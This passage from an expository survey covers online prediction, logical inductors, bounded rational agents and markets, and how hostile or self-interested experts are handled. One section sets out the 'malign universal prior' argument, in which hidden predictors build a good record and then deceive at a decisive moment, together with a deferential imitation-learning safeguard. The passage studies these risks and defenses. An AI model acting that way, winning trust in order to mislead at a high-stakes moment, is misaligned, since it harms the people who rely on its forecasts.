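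MarketMaker could in principle be given any of these fixed-point problems. Let f be a continuous function from lists of prices to lists of prices, and suppose that a trader's formula orders f(p) − p shares at prices p. Prices lie between 0 and 1, so if this trader buys x shares of a sentence at price q, then x ≤ 1 − q, and the trader gains at least x² if the sentence is true. Selling x shares likewise gains at least x² if the sentence is false. In the most favourable combination of truth values, the total gain is at least the sum of the squared orders. MarketMaker accepts prices on day n only if this gain is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so no order can exceed 2^(−n/2) shares. On day 10, each accepted price is within about 0.03 of the corresponding price in f(p), so the accepted prices are an approximate fixed point of f.

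A different algorithm would not necessarily avoid the problem, because some guarantees are hard to achieve by any method. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012) shows that a forecaster that could quickly pass calibration tests that vary smoothly with the forecast would give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in PPAD. The proof uses such a forecaster to guide simulated players in a game until their behaviour reveals an approximate Nash equilibrium.

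These results are about the worst case, and particular traders may be much easier to balance, as Kelly bettors are.

| Method | Work per round, besides running the experts or traders |
|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture or Hedge with N experts | About 2N multiplications |
| Market of N Kelly bettors | A weighted average and N updates of wealth |
| Traders who respond to one price | A binary search |
| Traders who respond to many prices | A fixed-point search, PPAD-hard in general |
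| Universal mixture | No program can do it |

### How long a logical inductor takes

Garrabrant and colleagues do not state a running time for their algorithm, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational prices. They expect a trade-off between the time spent computing each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge, but leave studying it to later work. They also prove that no logical inductor can have a computable bound on its speed of convergence that holds for every theorem.

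Suppose such a bound existed. For any theorem and any margin ε, it would give a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. We could then find out whether an arbitrary sentence is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. The first looks for a proof. The second looks for an ε and a day after the bound for that ε on which the price is 1 − ε or lower. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds for a small enough ε. One of the searches would always finish, so together they would decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, and no program can do that.

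A mathematician who wants a probability for one conjecture also can't direct the algorithm at it, and has to wait while the market prices everything else. Garrabrant and colleagues list "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds" among the algorithm's shortcomings.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on research into the risks of AI, raises a related objection, that the theory of logical inductors gives neither an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do nor a useful estimate of the computation it needs for a given task. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the argument about theorems shows that no computable estimate could cover every theorem. That argument does not rule out estimates for narrower tasks, such as learning the frequency of one digit in a sequence, but the theory doesn't supply those either. It therefore can't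 help someone decide whether a reasoner that has an hour of computing time can be trusted on a certain type of question.

### When answers arrive late

The usual regret bounds assume that a forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. This is often false for long computations, whose answers may arrive only after many other predictions. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) uses fair coins to illustrate the problem. A forecaster predicts the first coin once before seeing the result, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on.

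The best forecast is always 0.5, which has a squared loss of 0.25 per prediction, or 277.75 after four coins and 1,111 predictions. If the fourth coin lands heads, a gambler who always gives heads a probability of 1 has lost at most 111, because only the predictions about the first three coins can be wrong. The 0.5 forecaster then has a regret of at least 166.75, or 15% of the largest possible loss. The same happens whenever a later coin lands heads, because the latest coin always accounts for about nine tenths of the predictions.

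If the experts also include a gambler who always bets on tails, no forecaster can keep its average regret close to zero. To do so, it would have to favour the correct side in every coin toss before seeing the result.

A Bayesian mixture's regret bound also no longer applies when outcomes are delayed, because it requires each forecast to take all earlier outcomes into account. The mixture must make all thousand forecasts about the fourth coin with the weights it had after the third.

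One possible fix is to give later outcomes less weight, so that each coin counts about equally. But the problem returns if the blocks of predictions grow faster, such as when the kth coin covers 10 to the power 10ᵏ predictions. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor object that choosing weights to suit a particular environment is hardly different from picking the right forecaster in advance. They expect similar problems without coins. In a physics simulation, for example, one chaotic component might appear in many places, so a single lucky guess about it would count many times.

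Delays can be less harmful than this. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) shows that a single learner that knows how long each piece of feedback took can adjust its learning rate even when delays have no upper limit. But the adjustment depends on how much feedback is outstanding, and by the end of each block in the coin example, the learner is still waiting for feedback on about 90% of all its predictions so far.

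#### Counting each coin once

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor give up low regret and propose an algorithm called EvOp, short for "eventually optimal". For each pair of forecasters, EvOp finds a round in which their forecasts differ by more than a set margin. It waits for that round's outcome before choosing another, and compares the two forecasters' losses only in the chosen rounds. Each comparison includes a small bonus for the forecaster under assessment, so the longer a rival takes to show that it is better, the larger the lead it needs. EvOp copies the forecaster whose worst comparison with any rival is least bad, after adding a small penalty for forecasters further down its list.

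In the coin example, each coin now counts once. Over 20 coins, the gambler's expected loss is 10 and the 0.5 forecaster's loss is 5, so the gambler's advantage disappears. The process is slower, because 20 coins take more than 10¹⁹ rounds.

"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" proves that if some forecaster on the list gives the true probabilities for a subsequence of outcomes, and all those outcomes eventually arrive, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence become as good as that forecaster's. The theorem doesn't apply if the best available forecaster is good but doesn't give the true probabilities. For a finite list of forecasters who always give a forecast and keep disagreeing, the paper also bounds the time to convergence, but describes calling these bounds "weak" as "an understatement." The bound comes from repeatedly applying a function that combines the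 delay in feedback with the wait until forecasters next disagree. If each application multiplied the time by ten, 20 applications would again give 10²⁰ rounds.

The theorem is about random outcomes, but the results of computations are fixed. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor expect it to carry over to results that look random to every forecaster on the list. In 2016, however, they had no satisfactory definition of "random" for forecasters with limited computing time. They also see no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities for a claim and its negation to add up to 1.

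Logical induction uses budgets to limit the gamblers. Its Budgeter algorithm values unresolved shares at the lowest amount they could plausibly be worth, so it cuts a gambler's orders before the results are known.

### Bounded rational inductive agents

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies markets to decisions and replaces the fixed-point search with an auction. Its agent repeatedly chooses from a set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. One round might offer a choice between a sure 0.6 and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit, but an agent that can't should take the 0.6.

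A hypothesis in this theory is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. Each hypothesis has some wealth, and a round proceeds as follows:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and adopts the bid as its own estimate of the reward.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
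4. Every hypothesis under consideration receives a small allowance.

Suppose one hypothesis promises 0.9 for an option that yields 0.5, another promises 0.7 for an option that does yield 0.7, and both start with a wealth of 1. The first hypothesis wins the opening round, pays 0.9 and gets 0.5 back, so its wealth falls to 0.6, ignoring the allowance. In the next round it can bid only about 0.6, so the second hypothesis wins, pays 0.7 and gets 0.7 back. The first can't outbid it again until allowances raise its wealth above 0.7, at which point the agent tests it again and it loses money again.

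#### What the auction guarantees

An agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, the agent must justify rejecting any hypothesis that promises more than its estimate infinitely often. To do so, it must keep testing the hypothesis, and the total shortfall of rewards below promises in those tests, measured at the rounds in which it rejects the hypothesis, must grow without limit.

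The auction meets the first condition because no hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so wealth never becomes negative. The winners' total losses therefore cannot exceed the total allowances. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the ith hypothesis receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. These add up to at most 12.3 over 1,000 rounds, so the agent overestimates its reward by at most 0.0123 per round on average. After a million rounds, the limit is about 0.00002.

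The auction also meets the second condition. The total allowance each hypothesis receives grows without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. If the agent still rejects a hypothesis, the hypothesis's wealth must be below its promise, so it must have lost nearly all of its allowances in tests.

From these conditions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fast program can identify an option that always yields a reward of at least some computable amount, the agent's average reward is at least that amount in the long run. If no fast program can predict certain digits of π, an agent that repeatedly chooses between such digits and guaranteed amounts learns to value each digit at 0.5.

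The guarantee can have no practical effect for a very long time. Under the same allowance rule, if competing bids stay at 0.5, the hundredth hypothesis needs more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ rounds to accumulate enough allowance to outbid them. Allowances of 1/(√n × i²) also satisfy the theory's requirements and shorten this to about 6.3 million rounds, but they raise the limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds from 0.012 to about 0.10.

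#### Slightly more expensive than its hypotheses

To run an auction, the agent only has to find the largest bid. It has no fixed point to find, because hypotheses do not respond to one another's current bids. It can start with a few hypotheses from its infinite list and add others gradually. If each hypothesis needs time proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent needs time proportional to g(t)q(t), where q must grow without limit but can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The slower q grows, the later each new hypothesis starts bidding.

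The agent cannot be as cheap as its hypotheses. If it were, one of the hypotheses could run the agent's own program, recommend an option that the agent does not choose, and promise a reward of 1. This hypothesis would outpromise the agent infinitely often, but the agent would never test it, which breaks the second condition. (The argument assumes that the agent keeps facing real choices in which its estimate is below 1.)

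The agent lacks the relations between probabilities that logical induction provides. It estimates only the reward of the option it takes, and nothing makes its estimates for related questions consistent with each other. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could restore this kind of coherence.

#### Why not ask for low regret?

Regret compares an agent's reward with what another choice would have given, which is a problem when the rewards depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and nothing if it chooses B. An agent that takes A receives 0.5 when B would have given 1, and an agent that takes B receives nothing when A would have given 0.5. A deterministic agent therefore has a regret of 0.5 in every round, whichever option it takes. A bounded rational inductive agent learns to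 take A, because a hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct.

An agent can still achieve low average regret in such problems if it chooses at random and nothing in its environment can predict the draw. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that a computer program can nearly always do this. They object that low regret may then be the wrong goal, and show this with a version of Newcomb's problem, where rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. If the agent takes the first option with probability p, that option is worth 1/4 + p/2, and the second is worth p/4 more than the first.

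| Probability of taking the first option | Value of first option | Value of second option | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The agent eliminates its regret by always taking the second option, which gives it the lowest possible reward. This example won't persuade everyone, because some philosophers would defend the second option in Newcomb's problem on the grounds that it is worth at least as much for any fixed p. There is less dispute about the problem with options A and B, where a deterministic agent cannot achieve low regret.

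The weaker demand also doesn't determine which pattern of play two agents will reach in a game against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can settle on almost any pattern that gives each player more than it could secure alone with a fixed move. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes mutual cooperation, whereas agents that minimize regret end up defecting. The agents avoid the grain-of-truth problem because a hypothesis only has to promise a reward, not predict the other player.

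### Markets built to defeat a trader

A hypothesis that runs the agent's program and recommends the opposite is an example of diagonalization, a method of building a counterexample to a program from the program itself. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) uses diagonalization to explain why no trading program can guarantee a profit in every market. The paper restates known limits, but its construction is unusually simple.

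The countermarket can be set against any deterministic program that reads past prices and always returns an exact position in one asset. It runs the program at each step. The price then falls by 10% if the program holds shares, and rises by 10% if the program has sold borrowed shares or stays out. If a trader holds one share in the first period, sells one borrowed share in the second and then stays out, the price goes from 100 to 90, 99 and 108.9. The trader loses 10, then 9, then nothing. Trading costs nothing, and more computing time would not help the trader.

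The countermarket defeats only the trader it was built for. No market can defeat every trader, since one who always holds shares and one who always bets against them can't both lose on the same price change. For any computable sequence of prices that changes at every step, some program can compute the next price and profit every time. Whichever side can run the other's program wins, so a trader and a market can't both run each other's programs.

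Svozil's theorem requires exact positions. If a trader may instead output better and better approximations, it may never become clear whether its position is zero, and some traders can then guarantee a gain in at least one period of every computable price path. Even so, for each trader there is a computable path on which its total gain never becomes positive.

Logical inductors must withstand every polynomial-time trader with a single sequence of prices, something Svozil's construction is not designed to do. Logical inductors can do this because the criterion allows traders to make any finite profit, and because a theorem prover determines what the shares are worth. Regret bounds also remain valid, because they guarantee only performance close to that of the best expert, which may itself be losing money. Svozil suggests testing a trading strategy on reversed or rearranged price histories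 to find out what the strategy depends on.

### Working implementations

The tests on football odds, contest forecasts and disaster losses in earlier sections show that mixtures, expert algorithms and simulated Kelly markets run on ordinary data. The evidence for logical inductors, EvOp and bounded rational inductive agents is theoretical. None of the papers that introduced them reports an experiment with its algorithm, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor say that EvOp is not practical.

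Garrabrant and colleagues outline a practical version of logical induction. It would cover a limited domain, use traders that run in constant or linear time, and find roughly stable prices by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train neural networks. They are encouraged that practical methods for combining many predictors often work well, even though nobody can compute the universal mixture. When they wrote, nobody had tested whether the same would hold for logical patterns. One difficulty is that their proof depends on MarketMaker keeping the traders' total gains finite, and gradient descent doesn't guarantee this. A trader could therefore keep making small profits from errors in the prices.

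## Adversarial and strategic experts

Svozil's countermarket is an example of hostile data, because it sets each price change to make one trader lose. Experts can be hostile too, as when an umbrella maker pays a forecaster to predict rain on a chosen day. Others are merely self-interested, like a television forecaster who skews a prediction to keep their job.

Regret bounds hold for any data and any forecasts, even hostile ones, but they don't stop a hostile expert from choosing when the aggregate makes its errors. Self-interested experts are easier to handle, because a good rule for assigning weights can make honesty the best way to gain influence. Such a rule won't deter an expert who would give up all influence to have people act on one false forecast.

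### One false forecast

Suppose a mixture has 1,000 equally weighted experts, and only one always assigns probability 1 to the true outcome. Another 99 are hostile. They copy that expert for 100 days, then assign probability zero to the true outcome on day 101. The other 900 each assign probability zero to a true outcome at some point in the first 100 days, so their weights fall to zero. By day 101 the hostile experts hold 99% of the weight. The mixture assigns the true outcome a probability of 0.01 that day and loses 4.6 nats, and the hostile experts permanently lose all their weight.

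Eliminating the first 900 experts added ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of log loss. This brings the total to ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is the most the log-loss bound allows. The hostile experts led the true one 99 to 1 because there were 99 of them at the start. Matching its predictions gained them no weight relative to it. When outcomes are random, a hostile expert can also gain on the true one by luck, but the chance that the ratio of its weight to the true expert's ever grows k-fold is at most 1/k.

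By the earlier bound on mistakes, the mixture can give the actual outcome a probability of one half or less at most nine times, however well the hostile experts coordinate. But it could give the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 or less up to 65 times, and these smaller errors can matter because a false 10% chance of disaster may be enough to change a decision.

The bound counts every round equally, so a weather service that made only nine errors in a lifetime could make all nine on days when an engineer uses the forecast to decide whether to open a dam. The hostile experts lose weight after their errors, but this does not undo a flood. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a prediction of what a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. People who act on the prediction immediately will not learn of an error until a year after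 they have acted.

### Hostile programs in the universal mixture

The universal mixture contains every computable predictor, so it includes hostile experts without anyone adding them. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that these hostile programs, which he called malign, could hold much of the mixture's weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument step by step.

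The mixture weights programs by their length, regardless of how long they run, so a program that simulates a universe from simple laws can have a high weight. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A program for such a universe must specify the rules, a starting pattern from which intelligent life evolves, and a way of reading off a prediction, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. Xu guesses that all this would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes.

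Beings in that universe could work out that anyone who uses the mixture is in effect reading that cell. They could simulate our world and make the cell match our observations, so the mixture would weight their universe like any other expert with an excellent record. Once an important decision depended on the forecast, they could set the cell to whatever would lead us to act as they wished.

Such a program matters only if its weight is comparable to that of an honest one. The honest program might describe our own universe and then pick out our sensor within it, which takes many bits. The simulated beings, however, can work out which observers are worth deceiving, and their program needs no extra bits for this. Xu guesses that they would care about between one in a million and one in a billion of the universes they could try to predict, and about one in a thousand decisions in those universes.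 Concentrating on these cases would multiply their program's weight by between 10⁹ and 10¹², a gain of 30 to 40 bits. If malign programs had a net lead of 30 bits over the honest one, the mixture could assign the true observation a probability of at most one half on as many as 30 occasions.

Xu also answers several objections. A program that predicts well and then switches to false forecasts does not need extra code for the switch, because the switch follows from what the simulated beings decide to do. Beings with different aims might cancel each other out, but weight falls so steeply with program length that a single simple universe could dominate. The beings would also have to use their own computing power to simulate us, even though the mixture does not penalize running time. Xu considers it an empirical question whether they would find this worthwhile.

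The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) objects in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* that beings inside a program can't run the uncomputable universal mixture, or simulate anyone who does, to find out how to influence it. They would have to rely on approximations. Matolcsi (2024) thinks, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, that the malign-prior argument doesn't need the universal mixture and can be replaced by a more general argument. If so, switching to a different prior might not remove the problem.

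Wyeth (2025) used to reject the argument but takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The universal mixture does not favour hypotheses in which its data reach a reasoner inside the predicted world. The data could equally come from inside a star or a dust cloud, so a benign program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a decision maker's sensor. Simulators would care only about decision makers, so a program that describes the simulators already contains most of this information. Wyeth finds it unclear whether this saves more bits than it takes to describe the simulators' universe.

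The argument also requires that universe to be simple and to evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, and its inhabitants to have great computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. Their program loses weight whenever an important moment passes without the interference it predicted. Wyeth guesses that the universal mixture "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

Readers of Wyeth's post disagreed about how much the bound on total error helps. One argued that a mixture limited to programs of a certain length and running time would keep the bound and behave sensibly. Another replied that a program with its own goals could stay well within the bound and make false predictions only when they matter. The bound limits the number of errors but not the harm each one does, so both are right about the mathematics. Whether malign programs have enough weight to cause any errors depends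 on program lengths that nobody knows how to calculate.

A mixture of three rain forecasters doesn't raise this worry, since anyone can inspect all three. The worry becomes more serious as designers search larger sets of programs that nobody has read.

### Acting only where the leading models agree

If a single error could be disastrous, a reasoner can refuse to act on the majority's forecast while any credible expert disagrees. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply this idea to a program that imitates a human demonstrator. The imitator has a list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a Bayesian weight. At each step it does the following:

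1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. The designer chooses the small number α in advance.
2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives to the demonstrator's taking that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose, and updates the weights on the answer.

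Suppose the 1,000 experts in the earlier example were models of a demonstrator, and α was 0.001. On day 101 the true model would have 1% of the weight, enough for the imitator to keep it. The true model and the 99 hostile ones would not all agree on any action, so the lowest probability any of them gave each action would be zero, and the imitator would be certain to ask the demonstrator. The demonstrator's answer to that one question would eliminate all 99 hostile models.

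As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it cannot take an irreversible action that the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator keeps the true model forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is that model's prior weight. With w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, this is 99%. The proof resembles the argument that a gambler at fair odds has at most a 1/k chance of ever multiplying their money by k. If the true model produces the data, the reciprocal of its weight behaves like the gambler's money, and it would have to grow by a factor of w/α before the imitator could drop the model.

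Questions become rarer over time, but the theorem allows a huge number of them. If θ is the probability that the imitator asks at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most A(24/w + 12)/α³, where A is the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether it can be improved.

The simulation needed far fewer questions than the theorem allows. The imitator played a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. It had about half a million models, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client ever left. The theorem's limit for this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if the models start with equal weights, so the evidence that the method needs a manageable number of questions comes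 from the simulation. The simulation favoured the method in one respect, because the true model was deliberately included on the list.

The guarantee requires this in general. It also requires α to be well below w, which the designer has to estimate, and Cohen and colleagues give no general advice on how to do so. If malign programs had a lead of 30 bits over the truth, α would have to be below about 10⁻⁹, which would multiply the limit on the number of questions by at least 10²⁷. Finally, someone must be available to answer, which is possible when the question is what a demonstrator would do now but not when it is what next year's weather will be.

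### Manipulating a market

In a market of Kelly bettors, money limits manipulation just as weight does in a mixture. Suppose honest traders start with 90% of the money and a manipulator with 10%. The market then gives any sequence of outcomes at least 0.9 times the probability that the honest traders alone would have given it. The manipulator can therefore raise the market's total log loss by at most ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats, however long the market runs.

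This doesn't prevent a manipulator from moving the price sharply once. It can forecast well for years, build up a 99% share of the money, then bet it all against an event that the honest traders consider certain. The price of the event falls to 0.01, and the market loses 4.6 nats when the event happens. But the manipulator's good forecasts must already have reduced the market's loss by 4.5 nats, the natural logarithm of 90, so the net damage is still 0.105 nats. A manipulator can also stay out of the market until the important day, as a silent specialist does. Its share of the money then grows only if the other traders lose money as a group, which can't happen while they bet only among themselves.

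The limit assumes that no new money enters the market. A manipulator who brings in enough outside cash to hold 10% of the money every day can add as much as 0.105 nats each day. This is worth paying for if the manipulator gains more elsewhere than it costs. In the earlier example of Hanson's market maker, raising the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.8 costs about $22 on average if the true chance is 0.5. An umbrella shop that expects to earn more than that from the higher forecast has a reason to pay, although other traders can profit by moving the price back.

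#### When the price changes the outcome

The arithmetic offers less protection when people react to the price. Suppose a market prices the claim that a bank will fail this month. At any price up to 0.5, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 0.1. At any higher price, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 0.95. Manipulators with 60% of the money in the market bet as if the probability were 0.95, while honest traders with the rest bet as if it were 0.1. The price is 0.61, so depositors withdraw. If the bank fails, the manipulators' money grows by a factor of 1.56, while the honest traders lose 84% of theirs.

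The manipulators' forecast was accurate once enough people had seen it, and a price of 0.1 would also have been accurate. Regret can't be used to distinguish between these cases, because it is calculated only from the events that actually happened. False warnings can also go uncorrected when people act on them. If an expert predicts that opening a dam would cause a disaster, and the engineer keeps it shut, the prediction is never tested. A comment on Wyeth's post makes the same point about false predictions for actions that a reasoner is unlikely to choose.

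#### Logical inductors

A logical inductor's traders can also save up wealth to move prices once. The polynomial time limit on traders doesn't exclude the simulated universes in Xu's argument, because simulating a universe for a fixed number of steps takes constant time, and a polynomial can include a constant of any size. Listing traders with small time limits first would give these simulations tiny starting weights without excluding them.

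The logical induction criterion protects against adversarial and strategic experts only in the long run. It allows any finite number of errors, with no fixed limit like the nine errors in the earlier example. If a sentence can be neither proved nor disproved, no later theorem will settle the bet and expose the manipulation.

### Experts who want influence

Forecasters often have reasons to report probabilities that differ from their beliefs. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) mentions that consumer weather services may report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because people dislike getting wet without warning. The paper studies experts who care about their weight in an aggregate forecast. An expert with belief b reports a probability p, and the aggregator multiplies the expert's weight by a number f that depends on p and the outcome. Reporting p = b maximizes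 the expected weight for every belief b exactly when f is a proper scoring rule, the counterpart of a proper loss in which higher is better.

A proper loss does not guarantee this, because it matters how the algorithm turns losses into weights. Take an expert who believes in a 0.8 chance of rain and wants the highest expected weight before rescaling:

| Factor that multiplies the weight (y is 1 if it rains, 0 if not) | Best report for a belief of 0.8 |
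|---|---|
| 1 − η(p − y)² | 0.8 |
| exp(−2(p − y)²), as in Hedge with squared loss and η = 2 | 0.96 |
| The probability given to the outcome, as in Bayes' rule | 1 |
| 1 − η\|p − y\| | 1 |

In the first row, the weight decreases linearly with squared loss, so the report with the lowest expected loss also gives the expert the highest expected weight. The exponential in Hedge makes this relationship nonlinear, so an expert can raise its expected weight by exaggerating. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) recommends updates that are linear in the loss for this reason. Under Bayes' rule, an expert with a small weight has a reason to be honest if it maximizes the expected logarithm of its weight, as a Kelly bettor does with money. If it maximizes its expected weight instead, it bets everything, as a risk-neutral trader would.

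Useful information can be lost when experts exaggerate. In an example from Roughgarden and Schrijvers, two equally weighted experts hold beliefs of 0.49 and 1. Under the last update rule in the table, they report 0 and 1, so their reports tie, although their average belief is 0.745.

If the designer wants low absolute loss, some of the damage from selfish experts is unavoidable. With honest experts, an algorithm that always answers yes or no can keep its long-run loss to twice that of the best expert, and a randomized algorithm can match the best expert. With selfish experts, the usual yes-or-no algorithm can lose four times as much as the best expert would have lost by reporting honestly. Roughgarden and Schrijvers reduce this factor to 2 + √2, or about 3.41, by updating the weights with a proper scoring rule, and to 2.62 with randomization. They also prove that, under mild technical conditions,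 no randomized algorithm can bring the average regret to zero.

#### Betting weight instead of rescaling it

An expert's influence depends on its share of the total weight, and rescaling the weights can create a new reason to misreport. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one expert believes that the chance of rain is 0.5 and all the others report zero. If it rains, the others lose a lot of weight, so each unit of weight the first expert keeps is a larger share of the total. The first expert therefore benefits from reporting slightly above 0.5, which preserves more of its weight if it rains and less if it stays dry. With three experts and the first update rule in the table at η = 1/2, the best report is about 0.533, which raises the expert's expected share only from 0.3855 to 0.3857.

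Freeman and colleagues remove even this incentive by making each expert bet a fraction η of its weight against the others. If expert i has weight wᵢ and loss ℓᵢ, its new weight is

wᵢ(1 − η(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)),

where ℓ̄ is the weighted average of all the losses. What some experts gain, others lose, so the weights still add up to 1 and nobody has to rescale them. With η = 1/2, one wet day changes the weights of the three rain forecasters from 1/3 each to 0.278, 0.343 and 0.378. An expert's new weight falls in a straight line as its own loss rises, and the slope doesn't depend on the weather or on what the others report. With any proper loss, an expert who wants the largest expected weight in the next round can do no better than to be honest.

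The regret is at most 2√(T ln N) over T rounds with N experts, which is larger than Hedge's bound but grows at the same rate. In a test on forecasts of 267 American football games, the new rule had almost the same regret as the rescaled version when both received the same forecasts. Hedge did better, as expected from its stronger guarantee for squared loss. The test couldn't measure the benefit of honesty because the recorded forecasts did not change in response to the rule.

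#### Experts who plan ahead

Some experts care about later rounds too, especially if there is a single prize at the end. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice has no chance, although she is the best forecaster. Reporting 0 or 1 would raise her chance of winning to one half. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on the website Kaggle admitted to skewing predictions.

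Experts have less incentive to misreport when their chances of selection change gradually with their scores. Frongillo and colleagues prove that Follow the Regularized Leader algorithms with a suitable regularization penalty already keep reports close to beliefs, because an expert who strays more than a small distance from their belief lowers their own chance of selection, whatever the others do. The algorithm's regret, measured against the experts' true beliefs, then grows only as √T over T rounds, even if experts care about being selected in any combination of future rounds.

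*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) uses a lottery to achieve exact honesty. For each past round, its algorithm picks one expert at random and gives that expert a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the expert's loss in that round. The algorithm then follows the expert with the fewest points, using a small random number to break ties. A bold forecast can no longer produce an unusually good score, since one round adds at most one point. An expert can only lower its chance of getting that point, and under a strictly proper loss it does this best by reporting honestly.

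| Algorithm | Experts who have a reason to be honest | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Betting a fraction of the weight | Those who care about the next round | √(T ln N) |
| The same, seeing only one expert's report per round | Those who care about the next round | T^(2/3) (N ln N)^(1/3) |
| Follow the Regularized Leader | Those who care about any future rounds, approximately | √T for a fixed number of experts |
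| Lottery of penalty points | Those who care about any future rounds | √(TN), up to a logarithmic factor |
| The same, seeing only one expert's report per round | Those who care about any future rounds | T^(2/3) N^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor |

The lottery's disadvantage grows with the number of experts. With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, √(TN) is about 31,600, while √(T ln N) is about 2,600. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that every exactly honest method for experts who plan ahead must have this disadvantage, but they haven't proved it. Their guarantee assumes that each expert regards the rounds as independent, so it doesn't cover a forecaster who expects today's weather to affect both tomorrow's weather and rivals' forecasts of it.

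## Language models as traders and as Bayesian predictors

The guarantees for mixtures, expert algorithms and markets hold for any experts, so they also cover language models that state probabilities. But they don't establish whether language models can learn from one another's trades, or how much a group of similar models improves on a single one. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested both questions by building systems out of several models. Other researchers have asked whether a single network predicts like a Bayesian mixture on its own.

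### Pooling private information

A market of Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs averages those beliefs, and sometimes every possible average is inaccurate. Suppose a ticket pays out exactly when three independent signals are all Yes, and each signal has a one-half chance of being Yes. Three traders each see a different signal, and all three signals are Yes. Each trader gives the ticket a probability of 0.25, so every weighted average is also 0.25, although the traders together have enough information to be certain that it will pay out.

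Traders who draw conclusions from prices can do better. If the first trader moves the price to 0.25, the others can infer that the first signal is Yes, because otherwise the price would have gone to zero. The second trader then moves the price to 0.5, and the third moves it to 1.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether language models can reason this way. Three models at a time traded in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, using Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. Their prompts listed how far various trades would move the price, so they did not have to calculate this. The eight models ranged from one with four billion parameters, small enough to run locally, to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. In the first three of four information structures, each trader saw one of three signals. In the fourth, which was the hardest, each trader saw the other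 two signals instead.

The last two columns of the table give probabilities for the correct outcome, which was No in the second and fourth structures. The prices come from 1,772 markets that Galanis ran in January 2026.

| Structure | Ticket pays if | True signals | Average of private beliefs | Median final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.75 | Almost 1 |
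| Medium | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 0.83 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |

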